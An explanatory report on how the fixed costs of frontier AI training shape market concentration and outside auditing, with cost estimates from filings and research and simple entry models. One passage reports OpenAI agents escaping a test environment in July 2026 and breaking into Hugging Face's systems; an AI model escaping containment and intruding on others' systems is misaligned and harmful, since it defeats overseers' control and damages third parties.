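# How the fixed costs of training frontier AI models affect market concentration and independent auditing

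## How training costs could limit the number of developers and outside audits

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or close to the best available capability. A company that wants to sell one must pay for chips, electricity, data and researchers long before it serves a customer. Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable models. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether these costs will keep the number of developers that small. Another question is whether having only a few rich developers makes it harder for outside organisations to check the safety of their models.

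### Training, inference and what each costs

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large amount of text, images and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses, with less computation and a lot of human labour. "Training" covers both stages. Inference is running the finished model each time someone uses it. Both training and inference use compute, meaning the chips, data centres and energy needed to train or run models.

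Training a model and the research behind it are fixed costs, which do not depend on how much the model is used. Inference adds a marginal cost, the cost of serving one more unit of use. If a developer spends $1 billion to train a model and $1 to serve each unit, one billion units cost $2 billion in total, or $2 each, while ten billion units cost $11 billion, or $1.10 each. Economists call this fall in average cost economies of scale. A developer selling ten billion units could charge $1.20 and make a profit, while a rival with the same costs selling one billion would need to charge $2 to break even.

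The advantage shrinks when serving is expensive. If each unit cost $5 to serve, the same growth in sales would cut the average cost from $6 to $5.10, a drop of 15% instead of 45%. This applies to reasoning systems, which use more compute per request than older models did because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

The $1 billion is a round number. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a cost of over $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and speculation that its successor, GPT-5, cost about $1 billion. Such figures vary considerably depending on whether they include research staff and failed runs.

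A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. *Public Economics* (2025) defines it as spending on an input that has no working second-hand market, and treats sunk costs and economies of scale as independent in principle. A developer that quits can resell its chips or rent out its data centres, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity, salaries and months of chip time for a training run. The model also loses value once followers, which are developers that match frontier capability some months later and usually at lower cost, catch up. Some followers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and few buyers will pay much for an old model when an equal one is free.

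Sunk costs discourage new companies from entering a market. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, works through the opposite case, in which a firm can enter and leave without losing anything. A lone seller of ten billion units could then charge no more than $1.10 each, because at any higher price a newcomer would take all its customers. When the $1 billion fixed cost is sunk, a newcomer has to consider what prices will be after it enters. If two companies sell the same thing and compete the price down to the $1 cost of serving each unit, neither recovers its $1 billion, so a company that foresees this outcome stays out. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the problem with two ping-pong-ball factories.

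### The test for a natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Joskow gives the formal test. Write C(q) for a firm's cost of producing q units, and suppose several firms share a total output Q between them, producing q1, q2 and so on up to qk. The market is a natural monopoly if

C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2) + … + C(qk)

for every way of dividing the output, over the full range of demand. Economists call a cost function with this property subadditive.

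The developer with a $1 billion training cost passes the test. One firm can produce ten billion units for $11 billion, while two firms would need $12 billion however they split the work, because each has to train its own model. Every further firm adds another $1 billion. The example passes because it assumes that serving costs $1 a unit no matter how much one firm produces, an assumption that has nothing to do with the size of the fixed cost.

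The result can change if the cost of each additional unit rises as a firm grows. Suppose a firm fills its best data-centre sites at five billion units and pays $1.50 for each unit after that. One firm now needs $13.5 billion to produce ten billion units, while two firms producing five billion each still need $12 billion. The market is no longer a natural monopoly at that output, even though the fixed cost has not changed. Joskow makes the same point with the cost function C = 1 + q². One firm producing two units has a cost of 5, while two firms producing one unit each have a combined cost of 4. Two firms become less costly than one once total output exceeds about 1.41. A high fixed cost alone therefore does not make a market a natural monopoly, because the outcome also depends on how a firm's own size affects its costs. A worldwide chip shortage that raised prices for everybody would not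 favour two firms in this way, since dividing the work between them would not avoid the higher prices.

Passing the test may also matter little in practice. Duplicating a $1 billion training run adds about 9% to the cost of producing ten billion units and about 1% at a hundred billion. Goldstein and Salib reject the natural monopoly label for AI, largely because fixed costs are small relative to demand and following the leader costs little.

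A market that passes the natural monopoly test can still have more than one firm. Joskow notes that subadditive costs do not by themselves lead to a single seller, and his basic test assumes a single homogeneous product. AI models differ, and some buyers will pay for a second supplier even if one could serve everyone for less. The concern about auditing requires only a concentrated market, in which a few firms hold most of the market, and a market can be highly concentrated even if it fails the natural monopoly test.

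### Evaluations, audits and access

An evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. In an independent audit, an outside party judges a developer's models or safety practices against stated criteria. For example, a tester running an evaluation might find that a model completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. An auditor would then judge whether the developer's safeguards meet the standard set for a model of that ability. The auditor may be a nonprofit, a company or a public body.

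*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding definition of a frontier AI audit. Under this definition, the auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information, verify the developer's safety and security claims, and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper also uses "evaluation" more broadly, to include measuring the organisation as well as the model.

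How much an auditor can find out depends on their access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use three terms from software testing to describe access to a model. With black-box access, the auditor can write inputs and read outputs, as any customer could. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access opens the full internals, including the trained parameters, and lets the auditor train the model further, for example to see whether a dormant harmful capability comes back. A fourth category, outside-the-box access, covers training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results, and an auditor can have it without access to the model's internals, or the reverse.

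The term "grey-box access" has no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and configuration, without the model's internals, rather than for access to word probabilities. Anyone negotiating an audit is therefore better off listing the specific items they want than asking for "grey-box access".

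Auditors also differ in their access and independence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a spectrum. At one end is a small group of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with significant, continuing access. At the other is a large body of outside auditors who have more independence but see less.

### The claim in two links

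The claim that high training costs weaken outside scrutiny depends on whether high fixed costs lead to few developers and whether having few developers leads to weaker auditing.

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that high training costs and very low serving costs give the market a strong tendency towards concentration. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the same argument. GPT-4 had a clear technological lead when Vipra and Korinek first wrote, but a year later Korinek and Vipra (2024) found the market "very dynamic and in a state of flux". According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), open-weight models and rented cloud capacity lower some barriers but leave companies dependent on advanced chips and the largest cloud providers.

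The number of frontier developers also depends on how "frontier" is defined. Brundage and colleagues include systems up to a year behind the best. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the open-weight developers following the leaders are about six months behind, so the one-year limit includes several companies that a list of the top three or four would omit.

The link from training costs to concentration and the link from concentration to weak audits can each fail without the other. If many developers thrive despite high training costs, something else must explain weak audits, such as trade secrecy or the lack of a legal duty to allow them. If concentration doesn't harm auditors, it is a matter for competition authorities and gives audit funders no reason to act.

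A weak audit does not by itself show that market concentration limits outside auditing. In July 2026, OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They worked through seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. These limits were tight, but OpenAI might have set the same ones in a market with many developers.

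### Four possible harms and one possible benefit

The second link tends to blur the difference between having few developers and having rich ones. Some of the harms below would result from the size of developers' budgets even if there were many developers. The harms and the benefit are all hypotheses to be tested.

Developers may bid up the price of staff and compute for auditors, who hire from the same pool of researchers and rent the same kinds of chips. A nonprofit cannot match the pay of a company with billions in revenue. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects Scaling and Market Structure in Artificial Intelligence* describes a limited pool of people able to build leading systems and fierce competition that drives up their cost. But if competition raises pay, ten rich developers should raise it more than three would, so the harm to auditors seems to come more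 from developers' wealth than from their small number. Auditors' pay and vacancy records, over years in which the number of developers changed, would help separate the two effects.

A second possible harm is that independent auditors cannot afford to retrain a model to check a developer's claim, whereas in much of science a rival laboratory can repeat an experiment. For example, a developer might say that leaving certain data out of training removed a dangerous skill. The direct check would be to train the model again with that data included, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Only another frontier developer could pay for that, and it has little reason to. How much this matters depends on how many safety claims need a full training run to check. Auditors can check many others by querying the finished model, training it a little further or reading the developer's records, and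 repeating the training at a smaller scale may settle some of the rest.

When there are few developers, auditors may also come to depend on a few clients. An auditor with four clients of equal size loses a quarter of its income when one leaves, compared with a twentieth if it has twenty. Fear of that loss could lead an auditor to soften its findings even if no one asks it to. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Researchers could test for this effect by measuring the share of an auditor's income that comes from its largest client and checking whether findings become milder as that share rises. If a government or a foundation pays for the audit, this pressure mostly disappears, though the auditor may then depend on its funder.

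The fourth harm is that auditors have little bargaining power. An auditor refused access has few other developers to turn to, so it may accept poor terms to stay in business. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. If there were more developers, an auditor could find other work, but it would still lack the information it was refused, since examining one company's model reveals little about another's. However, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that as more companies compete, they become less transparent and more restrictive about their data and model designs. If so, auditors in a crowded market could have more potential clients but learn less about each one.

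Despite these harms, having fewer developers could make outside audits easier. One competent team might be able to examine every frontier model if four companies make them, but not if forty do. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors who work with several companies to spot common patterns and carry good practice from one to another, which is simpler when one team can cover the whole field. A fair measure of coverage is the share of new frontier models that an outside auditor examined before release. The benefit also depends on developers agreeing to be audited, since a quarter of the field goes unexamined if one developer in four refuses.

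## Estimating what a frontier model costs to develop

Depending on the source, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, more than $100 million or $800 million. All three figures are defensible, but they cover different things. The $40 million covers electricity and wear on the chips during one training run, the figure of more than $100 million also includes experiments and salaries, and the $800 million is the purchase price of the hardware. To estimate how many developers a market can hold, an analyst needs a figure for everything a developer must spend to stay at the frontier, regardless of how much it sells. Analysts can estimate this by pricing the final training run, adding up a company's research compute, or reading its accounts.

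### Pricing the final training run

The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced these runs for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each of which was among the ten most compute-intensive at its release. They started from the price of the chips and added a share for servers and networking. Chips remain usable after a run ends, so the method charges each model only for the value the chips lose while the run lasts:

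cost of hardware ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which chips lose value as better ones come out.

Suppose a developer spends $800 million on 20,000 chips, at $40,000 each including servers and networking, and trains a model on them for 90 days. The run uses 43.2 million chip-hours, which cost about $64 million under the formula, and electricity adds a few million more. Renting the same chips at $2 an hour would cost about $86 million. A newcomer that has to buy its own hardware must raise the full $800 million, while a developer that keeps using the chips for other work has a cost closer to $64 million. For the models in the study, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high on average as those from the formula. Cottier and colleagues think rental prices overstate what large developers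 pay, because most own their chips or have private deals.

For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, "The rising costs of training frontier AI models" also estimates development costs beyond the final training run. It multiplies the compute in that run by between 1.2 and 4 to allow for experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, which raises GPT-4's estimated hardware cost to $90 million. It estimates research staff costs from the list of contributors to each model. If each of GPT-4's 284 contributors gave a fifth of their time at $330,000 a year, the median values in the study, staff cost about $19 million for each year of work. Including equity, staff made up 29% to 49% of the total for the four models. The estimates omit data-centre buildings, the purchase of training data and the people who run the machines.

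Across the 41 models, the cost of a final training run grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cottier and colleagues extrapolated this trend from GPT-4 and forecast that a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The trend held for a while. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges imply a cost of about $390 million. The estimate is loose, since the low ends give $130 million and the high ends give $1.2 billion. GPT-4.5 came out about two years after GPT-4, and growth of 2.4-fold a year over that time would raise GPT-4's cost of $40 million to $230 million, or roughly $460 million at rental prices.

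OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute in its final training run than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, even though OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The smaller run is hard to reconcile with some people's guess that GPT-5 cost $1 billion, unless the guess includes research. It also weakens the 2024 forecast, which extrapolates the cost of final runs, a figure that no longer tracks developers' total spending. Developers seldom publish the cost of a single run, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether one has passed $1 billion.

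### Adding up research compute

Most of a developer's spending on research compute goes to work that never becomes a product. Researchers test ideas at small scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models that the company never releases. A leading developer can't skip this work because it has no other way to learn which design is worth a large training run.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors put training compute at $3 billion and inference at $1.8 billion. They also reported a $1 billion annual charge for research compute, the cost of which OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research compute and $5 billion for total research and development compute. If OpenAI used three years instead, that total would be $6 billion. The documents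 date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections.

Only about $500 million of that $5 billion went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examines whether other companies follow the same pattern, using two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their research compute costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

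| Developer | Research compute over about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares depend on converting calculations to dollars, which is useful when outsiders don't know how many chips a company used. Denain and Wu divided the number of calculations needed to train each model by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical peak in most kinds of training. For example, a model that needs 2 × 10²⁵ calculations takes about 22 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion calculations a second, running at a quarter of that speed. At $2 an hour, the run costs $45 million. If the chips reach only 15% of their peak, the cost rises to $75 million.

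OpenAI's ten-to-one ratio of spending on research compute to spending on the final training run is well above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues used. Cottier and colleagues set out to count the experiments behind one model, whereas Epoch AI counted all the research computing OpenAI did in a year, including work on models that came out later or not at all. The wider count is better for estimating what it costs to stay in the market, since the company has to pay for abandoned projects too.

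Counting research compute still leaves out salaries, which were a large share of the development cost of the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail. Estimating research compute also requires documents that companies rarely release.

### Reading the accounts

A company's accounts cover all its costs, including the salaries and data purchases that the other methods miss, but it is hard to separate the cost of developing models from the cost of selling them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the headline figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which leaked to the press, as $34 billion of costs and $13.07 billion of revenue. OpenAI expected to spend $9 billion on research compute that year, only about a quarter of those costs. Treating the whole $34 billion as the cost of developing models would greatly overstate it.

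Anthropic's accounts allow a better estimate. On 26 October 2026 the company, which makes the Claude models, published the prospectus that US law requires before a public share sale. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the prospectus to break down the company's compute spending.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Origin of the figure |
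|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Cost of revenue (serving paying customers) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware estimate |

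The last row is what remains of the compute bill after subtracting the two rows above it. Those two rows are upper limits, since some of the cost of revenue may not be compute, so the remainder is a lower limit. On these figures, at least 66% of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 went on something other than serving users. "Internal use" means Anthropic's own staff running Claude. This is technically inference, but much of it supports research and doesn't depend on the number of customers, so it is reasonable to leave it in the fixed cost.

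The split is less certain than the totals, because Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them among training, research and customers. The $2.38 billion therefore depends on the company's own method of allocating shared costs, and any error in it carries directly into the $5.93 billion. A company about to sell shares has some reason to assign shared chips to research, because that makes serving customers look more profitable. No source suggests that Anthropic did this, but the published totals would not show it.

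An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter figures. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.96 billion for the quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that compute and infrastructure accounted for $18.81 billion of the $34.5 billion in operating expenses for the first nine months. Subtracting the first half leaves $9.86 billion for the third quarter, more than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the previous six months.

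About half of that, $5.0 billion, was compute that Anthropic rented at short notice. The company told investors that this compute costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, so part of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more computing. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* adds that Anthropic expects to use more short-notice compute in the near term.

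Tom's Hardware's split stops at the end of June, and extending it requires a guess about how those short-term chips were used. If at least 66% of the compute bill again went on training, research and internal use, the amount for the third quarter was about $6.5 billion. But Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its capacity, so most of it may have gone to serving customers. If all $5.0 billion did, on top of the roughly $1.5 billion that serving cost in an average quarter of the first half, about $3.3 billion was left for training, research and internal use. The true figure is probably between the two.

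These numbers are provisional. The annual accounts in a US share prospectus must be audited, but Rijo notes that Anthropic's 2026 figures are unaudited. The company was still revising the prospectus two weeks later. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, states on its cover that its contents are incomplete and may change.

### Why the useful figure is a cost per year

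An AI developer has to keep spending because followers soon catch up, whereas a factory owner can build once and sell for decades. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year, and concludes that a company would struggle to hold a market advantage with a model that stays at the same level of capability.

The revenue a developer needs each year depends as much on how long its model sells as on what the model cost to develop. If a model costs $3 billion and sells well for three years, the developer needs to recover $1 billion a year. If rivals overtake it after six months and the developer replaces it at the same cost, the developer needs to recover $6 billion a year. Supporting each developer then takes six times as much market revenue.

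Anthropic's third quarter gives some indication of what happens when a developer loses its lead. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew 47% over the previous quarter, after growing 144% in the quarter before that. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its rivals', and notes that some users disliked several of its releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. It also lists other possible causes, including a seasonal dip and problems over data retention, so this one quarter isn't conclusive evidence of the effect of losing a lead. Anthropic also told investors that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

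Doubling the first-half estimate gives the simplest annual figure, about $12 billion. This is a lower bound because it covers only compute and ignores the growth in spending after June. Using the two third-quarter estimates, and assuming that the fourth quarter matches the third, gives a range of $12.6 billion to $18.9 billion for training, research and internal compute in 2026.

Research staff are an additional cost. Anthropic's operating expenses for the first half were about $17 billion. Of that, $8.95 billion went to compute and $3.2 billion to sales, marketing and payments to partners, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. That leaves roughly $5 billion over the six months for salaries, stock-based pay, administration and everything else. If we assume that half of this went to developing models, it would add about $5 billion a year to development costs.

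The full fixed cost of a leading developer in 2026 is then around $20 billion a year, with $12 billion as a better-documented floor. Anthropic is only one company, but OpenAI's projected $9 billion of research compute for 2025 is of the same order after allowing for a year's growth. The $20 billion and $12 billion figures will date quickly. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs for the first nine months of 2026 were up 329% on the same months of 2025.

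A company could build a competitive model for less than $20 billion, which is what one leader chose to spend while trying to stay ahead of rivals who were doing the same. A follower that copies methods the leaders have proved should need fewer experiments. Denain and Wu found mixed evidence for this. MiniMax spent a larger share of its research compute on final runs, as one would expect of a company that can skip some exploration, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

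### Long-term compute commitments

Developers reserve chips and data centres years before they use them, and the sums committed far exceed any single year's costs. By the November amendment, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. It expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030 and to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026.

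The October version of the filing left the total blank, and journalists who added up the contracts got different answers. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counted $630 billion in seven contracts, while Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion by including deals for which Anthropic had given only an estimate or a maximum. Such a total means little without a list of the contracts it includes, with each amount marked as a minimum, a maximum or an estimate.

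Some of the contracts bind Anthropic much more tightly than others. It must pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract. A similar contract with Google was worth at least $114.5 billion in October and about $121.3 billion a week later. (Both companies also invest in Anthropic, resell its models and compete with it.) By contrast, Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI for up to $120.5 billion of capacity lets either side leave on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

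Tully put the non-cancellable part of his seven contracts at 70%. According to AdValorem's investment note *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), about $213.8 billion of the larger November total is for arrangements that Anthropic can terminate or that still depend on some condition. The remaining amount, about $680 billion or 76%, would be harder to get out of. These obligations are much like sunk costs, because a developer that left the market would still owe the money, less whatever it could recover by letting others use the capacity.

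Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in early 2026 that a company goes bankrupt if it bases its purchases on tenfold annual growth and gets only fivefold.

Commitments belong in a separate column from annual fixed costs because the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next. Reserving chips in advance also turns some marginal costs into fixed ones. Once Anthropic has promised to pay for a data centre, it pays the same amount whether or not the chips are used, so even the capacity meant for customers is a fixed cost for the length of the contract. Over a longer period, the company can match its capacity to its sales, and the cost of serving customers becomes marginal again. An analyst therefore has to choose a time horizon before deciding which costs count as fixed. A horizon of several years makes more sense than a single quarter for estimating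 how many developers can survive.

Commitments hint at where annual costs are heading. Payments of $69.8 billion are due within a year, compared with a compute bill of about $39 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. If two-thirds of the $69.8 billion went on training, research and internal use, as in the first half of 2026, that would be about $46 billion. If half did, it would be $35 billion. The lower share is quite plausible, because Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply, and some of the new capacity will presumably go to them. Neither figure is a forecast, because payments don't exactly match the expense a company records in the same year, but both suggest that $20 billion could look low by the end of 2027.

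### Common errors

The most common mistake is to quote the cost of the final run as the cost of the model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for instance, reported a low training cost that covered a final run but not the research behind it. If Anthropic's final runs took about a tenth of its research compute, as OpenAI's did in 2024, they would have cost roughly $0.6 billion in the first half of 2026. An analyst who used that figure instead of the $5.93 billion would conclude that the market could support ten times as many leading developers.

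Counting serving as training makes the estimate too high. All of Anthropic's compute in the same six months cost $8.95 billion, about 50% more than the part that Tom's Hardware assigns to training, research and internal use. The same mistake would have nearly doubled the estimate for the first half of 2025, when serving paying customers took up to 44% of the compute bill. Comparing one developer's total compute with another's research compute can therefore make two similar companies look very different.

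Adding commitments to annual cost is also wrong. Anthropic records the expense of a contract as the capacity becomes available, so payments under existing contracts are already in the $8.95 billion. Adding the $69.8 billion due over the next year to that year's compute bill would count many of the same chips twice. Adding the full $895.4 billion would count up to twenty years of capacity as a single year's cost.

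The net loss, which made most of the headlines, is also misleading, in a less obvious way. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. Accounting rules treat a rise in their value as a loss to the company, so Anthropic's loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. Its operating loss, which excludes that charge and other financial items, was $693 million.

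## Working out how many developers revenue can support

Staying at the frontier in 2026 costs a developer roughly $20 billion a year, and at least $12 billion. How many such developers the market can support depends on how much customers spend and how much of that money is left after the cost of answering their requests. Economists estimate the number with an entry model, in which companies keep joining a market until one more would lose money.

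### A simple entry model

Let S be what customers spend on frontier models in a year, F one developer's annual fixed cost, and N the number of developers. In the simplest version, all developers have the same costs and sell the same product. Each decides how much to supply, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total supply. Economists call this Cournot competition. Demand is unit-elastic: customers spend the same total S at any price, so halving the price doubles the quantity they buy.

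If the developers together supply Q units, the price is S/Q. A developer that supplies x of those units, at a serving cost of c each, makes

profit before fixed cost = x × (S/Q − c)

Each extra unit brings in a sale but lowers the price of all the others. The developer therefore expands only until S × (Q − x)/Q² = c, when one more unit would add nothing to its profit. With N equal developers, x is Q/N, and the condition becomes

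price = c × N/(N − 1)

If serving a unit costs $1, the price is $1.50 with three developers, $1.33 with four and $1.17 with seven. Each developer takes in S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of it after serving costs, which leaves S/N² to pay for everything else. Developers enter as long as S/N² is more than F, so entry stops near

N = √(S/F)

*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) credits this formula to the economist John Sutton and his book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

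If S is $150 billion, a little over twice Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue, the market can support 3.5 developers when each has fixed costs of $12 billion, 2.5 when each has $24 billion, and 7 when each has $3 billion. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody has a reliable figure for S. In practice, 3.5 means three developers, each with $16.7 billion to cover its $12 billion of fixed costs. A fourth would reduce that to $9.4 billion each, and all four would lose money.

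Because of the square root, doubling customer spending raises the number of developers by only 41%, and supporting twice as many developers requires four times the spending. Each new developer takes a share of the revenue and lowers the price that all developers charge. Dividing S by F leaves out this fall in price and the cost of serving customers, so in the $12 billion case it gives 12.5 developers instead of 3.5.

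S should include only what customers pay for the models. It should exclude chipmakers' revenue, which is a cost to developers. Amazon and Google resell Anthropic's models, so the same dollar can appear in two companies' accounts, and S should count it only once.

### How the type of competition changes the answer

Under pure price competition (Bertrand competition), the market supports one developer whether F is $3 billion or $24 billion, because a second would push the price down to the cost of serving.

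The market can support more developers when their products differ. Goldstein and Salib point out that some users find Claude's "personality" less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at mathematics while another is better at code. Suppose these preferences are strong enough for each developer to keep 40% of its revenue after serving costs, however many rivals it has. Each then has 0.4 × S/N to cover its fixed cost, and entry stops when N reaches 0.4 × S/F.

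| Annual fixed cost | Same product, competing on price | Same product, competing on quantity | Different products, 40% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 1 | 7.1 | 20 |
| $12 billion | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| $20 billion | 1 | 2.7 | 3 |
| $24 billion | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

S is $150 billion in every row. Differentiation matters a lot when fixed costs are low but has no effect when they are $24 billion, because 2.5 developers competing on quantity would already have margins of 40%.

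The last column is a maximum. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008), which applies Sutton's theory to genetically modified crops, explains that when products differ, the same market can end up with a separate firm in each niche or a few firms selling in all of them. A developer that offers both a cheap chat model and an expensive coding model, for example, fills two niches. Sutton's theory therefore predicts a lower bound on concentration, but not how far above it a market will end up.

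In November 2024 the market looked close to pure price competition. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) reported that leading developers' prices barely covered their variable costs. The models were also close substitutes. In a ranking based on users' side-by-side comparisons, OpenAI's best model had only a 57.7% chance of beating the best model from Anthropic, which was then in fourth place. Yet 16 developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4, although pure price competition would predict only one such developer.

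Part of the explanation is that investors put money in because they expected the market to become far larger. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the whole generative AI market in 2023, and OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on research and development compute the following year. With those numbers, the quantity model gives 0.8 of a developer. S therefore has to be the revenue that companies expect over the life of their investment. If investors lower their expectations, the market can support fewer developers even if current sales are growing.

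Some developers also have reasons to be in the market other than revenue from AI customers. Meta gave away its Llama models because it makes its money from advertising, and free models didn't reduce that income. Such a company can stay in the market without earning F from AI customers, so counting it among the developers that S supports makes the market look more profitable than it is.

Long-term commitments can also keep developers in the market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* compared 31 chemical products and found that, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry, products with a higher ratio of sunk to variable costs had more producers. This is consistent with barriers to exit, where firms stay because they would recover little by leaving. A frontier developer with contracts it can't cancel faces a similar barrier. Suppose F is $20 billion but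 a developer that left would save only half of it. A new company would enter only if it expected to earn at least $20 billion after serving costs, so entry would stop at 2.7 developers. Existing developers would stay if they earned more than $10 billion, so the market could hold 3.9 of them until their contracts ran out.

### When developers choose their own fixed cost

The analysis so far treats F as given, like the price of the smallest factory that can make a product efficiently. But frontier developers choose how much to spend on training and research. Sutton's theory separates exogenous sunk costs, which the technology determines, from endogenous ones, which firms choose to make customers willing to pay more.

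When customers spend more, a better product becomes more valuable to the firm that has it. Every firm therefore has a reason to spend more on quality, and the extra spending uses up revenue that could have supported another competitor. In Sutton's model a product has quality u, starting at 1, and customers buy whichever one gives them the most quality per dollar. A firm's fixed cost is

F = F₀ + (a/γ) × (u^γ − 1)

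F₀ is the basic cost of entry and a is the price of a unit of research. The exponent γ, which is greater than 1, determines how quickly further improvements become more expensive. Once research makes up most of the fixed cost, raising quality by 1% raises F by about γ%.

A firm stops improving its product when the extra profit no longer covers the extra research. Combining that condition with F = S/N², the point where entry stops, gives

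N + 1/N − 2 = (γ/2) × [1 − (F₀ − a/γ)/F]

As the market grows, F grows with it and the bracket approaches 1. In a very large market, the number of firms therefore settles where

N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2

Customer spending has dropped out of the equation, along with the basic cost of entry and the price of research. Only γ is left.

| γ | Cost of doubling quality | Firms in a very large market |
|---|---|---|
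| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 |
| 6 | 64 times as much | 4.8 |
| 10 | about 1,000 times as much | 6.9 |

If γ is 2, a market of any size can support only two or three leading firms. Larger values allow more, because further research soon costs firms more than it earns and they stop outspending one another.

Growth can even reduce the number of firms. In Ford and Stern's example, with F₀ = 101, a = 300 and γ = 2, firms spend nothing extra on quality until S reaches about 1,000, and their number rises to 3.2. They then start competing on research, and the number of firms falls towards 2.6. When S reaches 10,000, each firm's fixed cost has grown from 101 to about 1,400.

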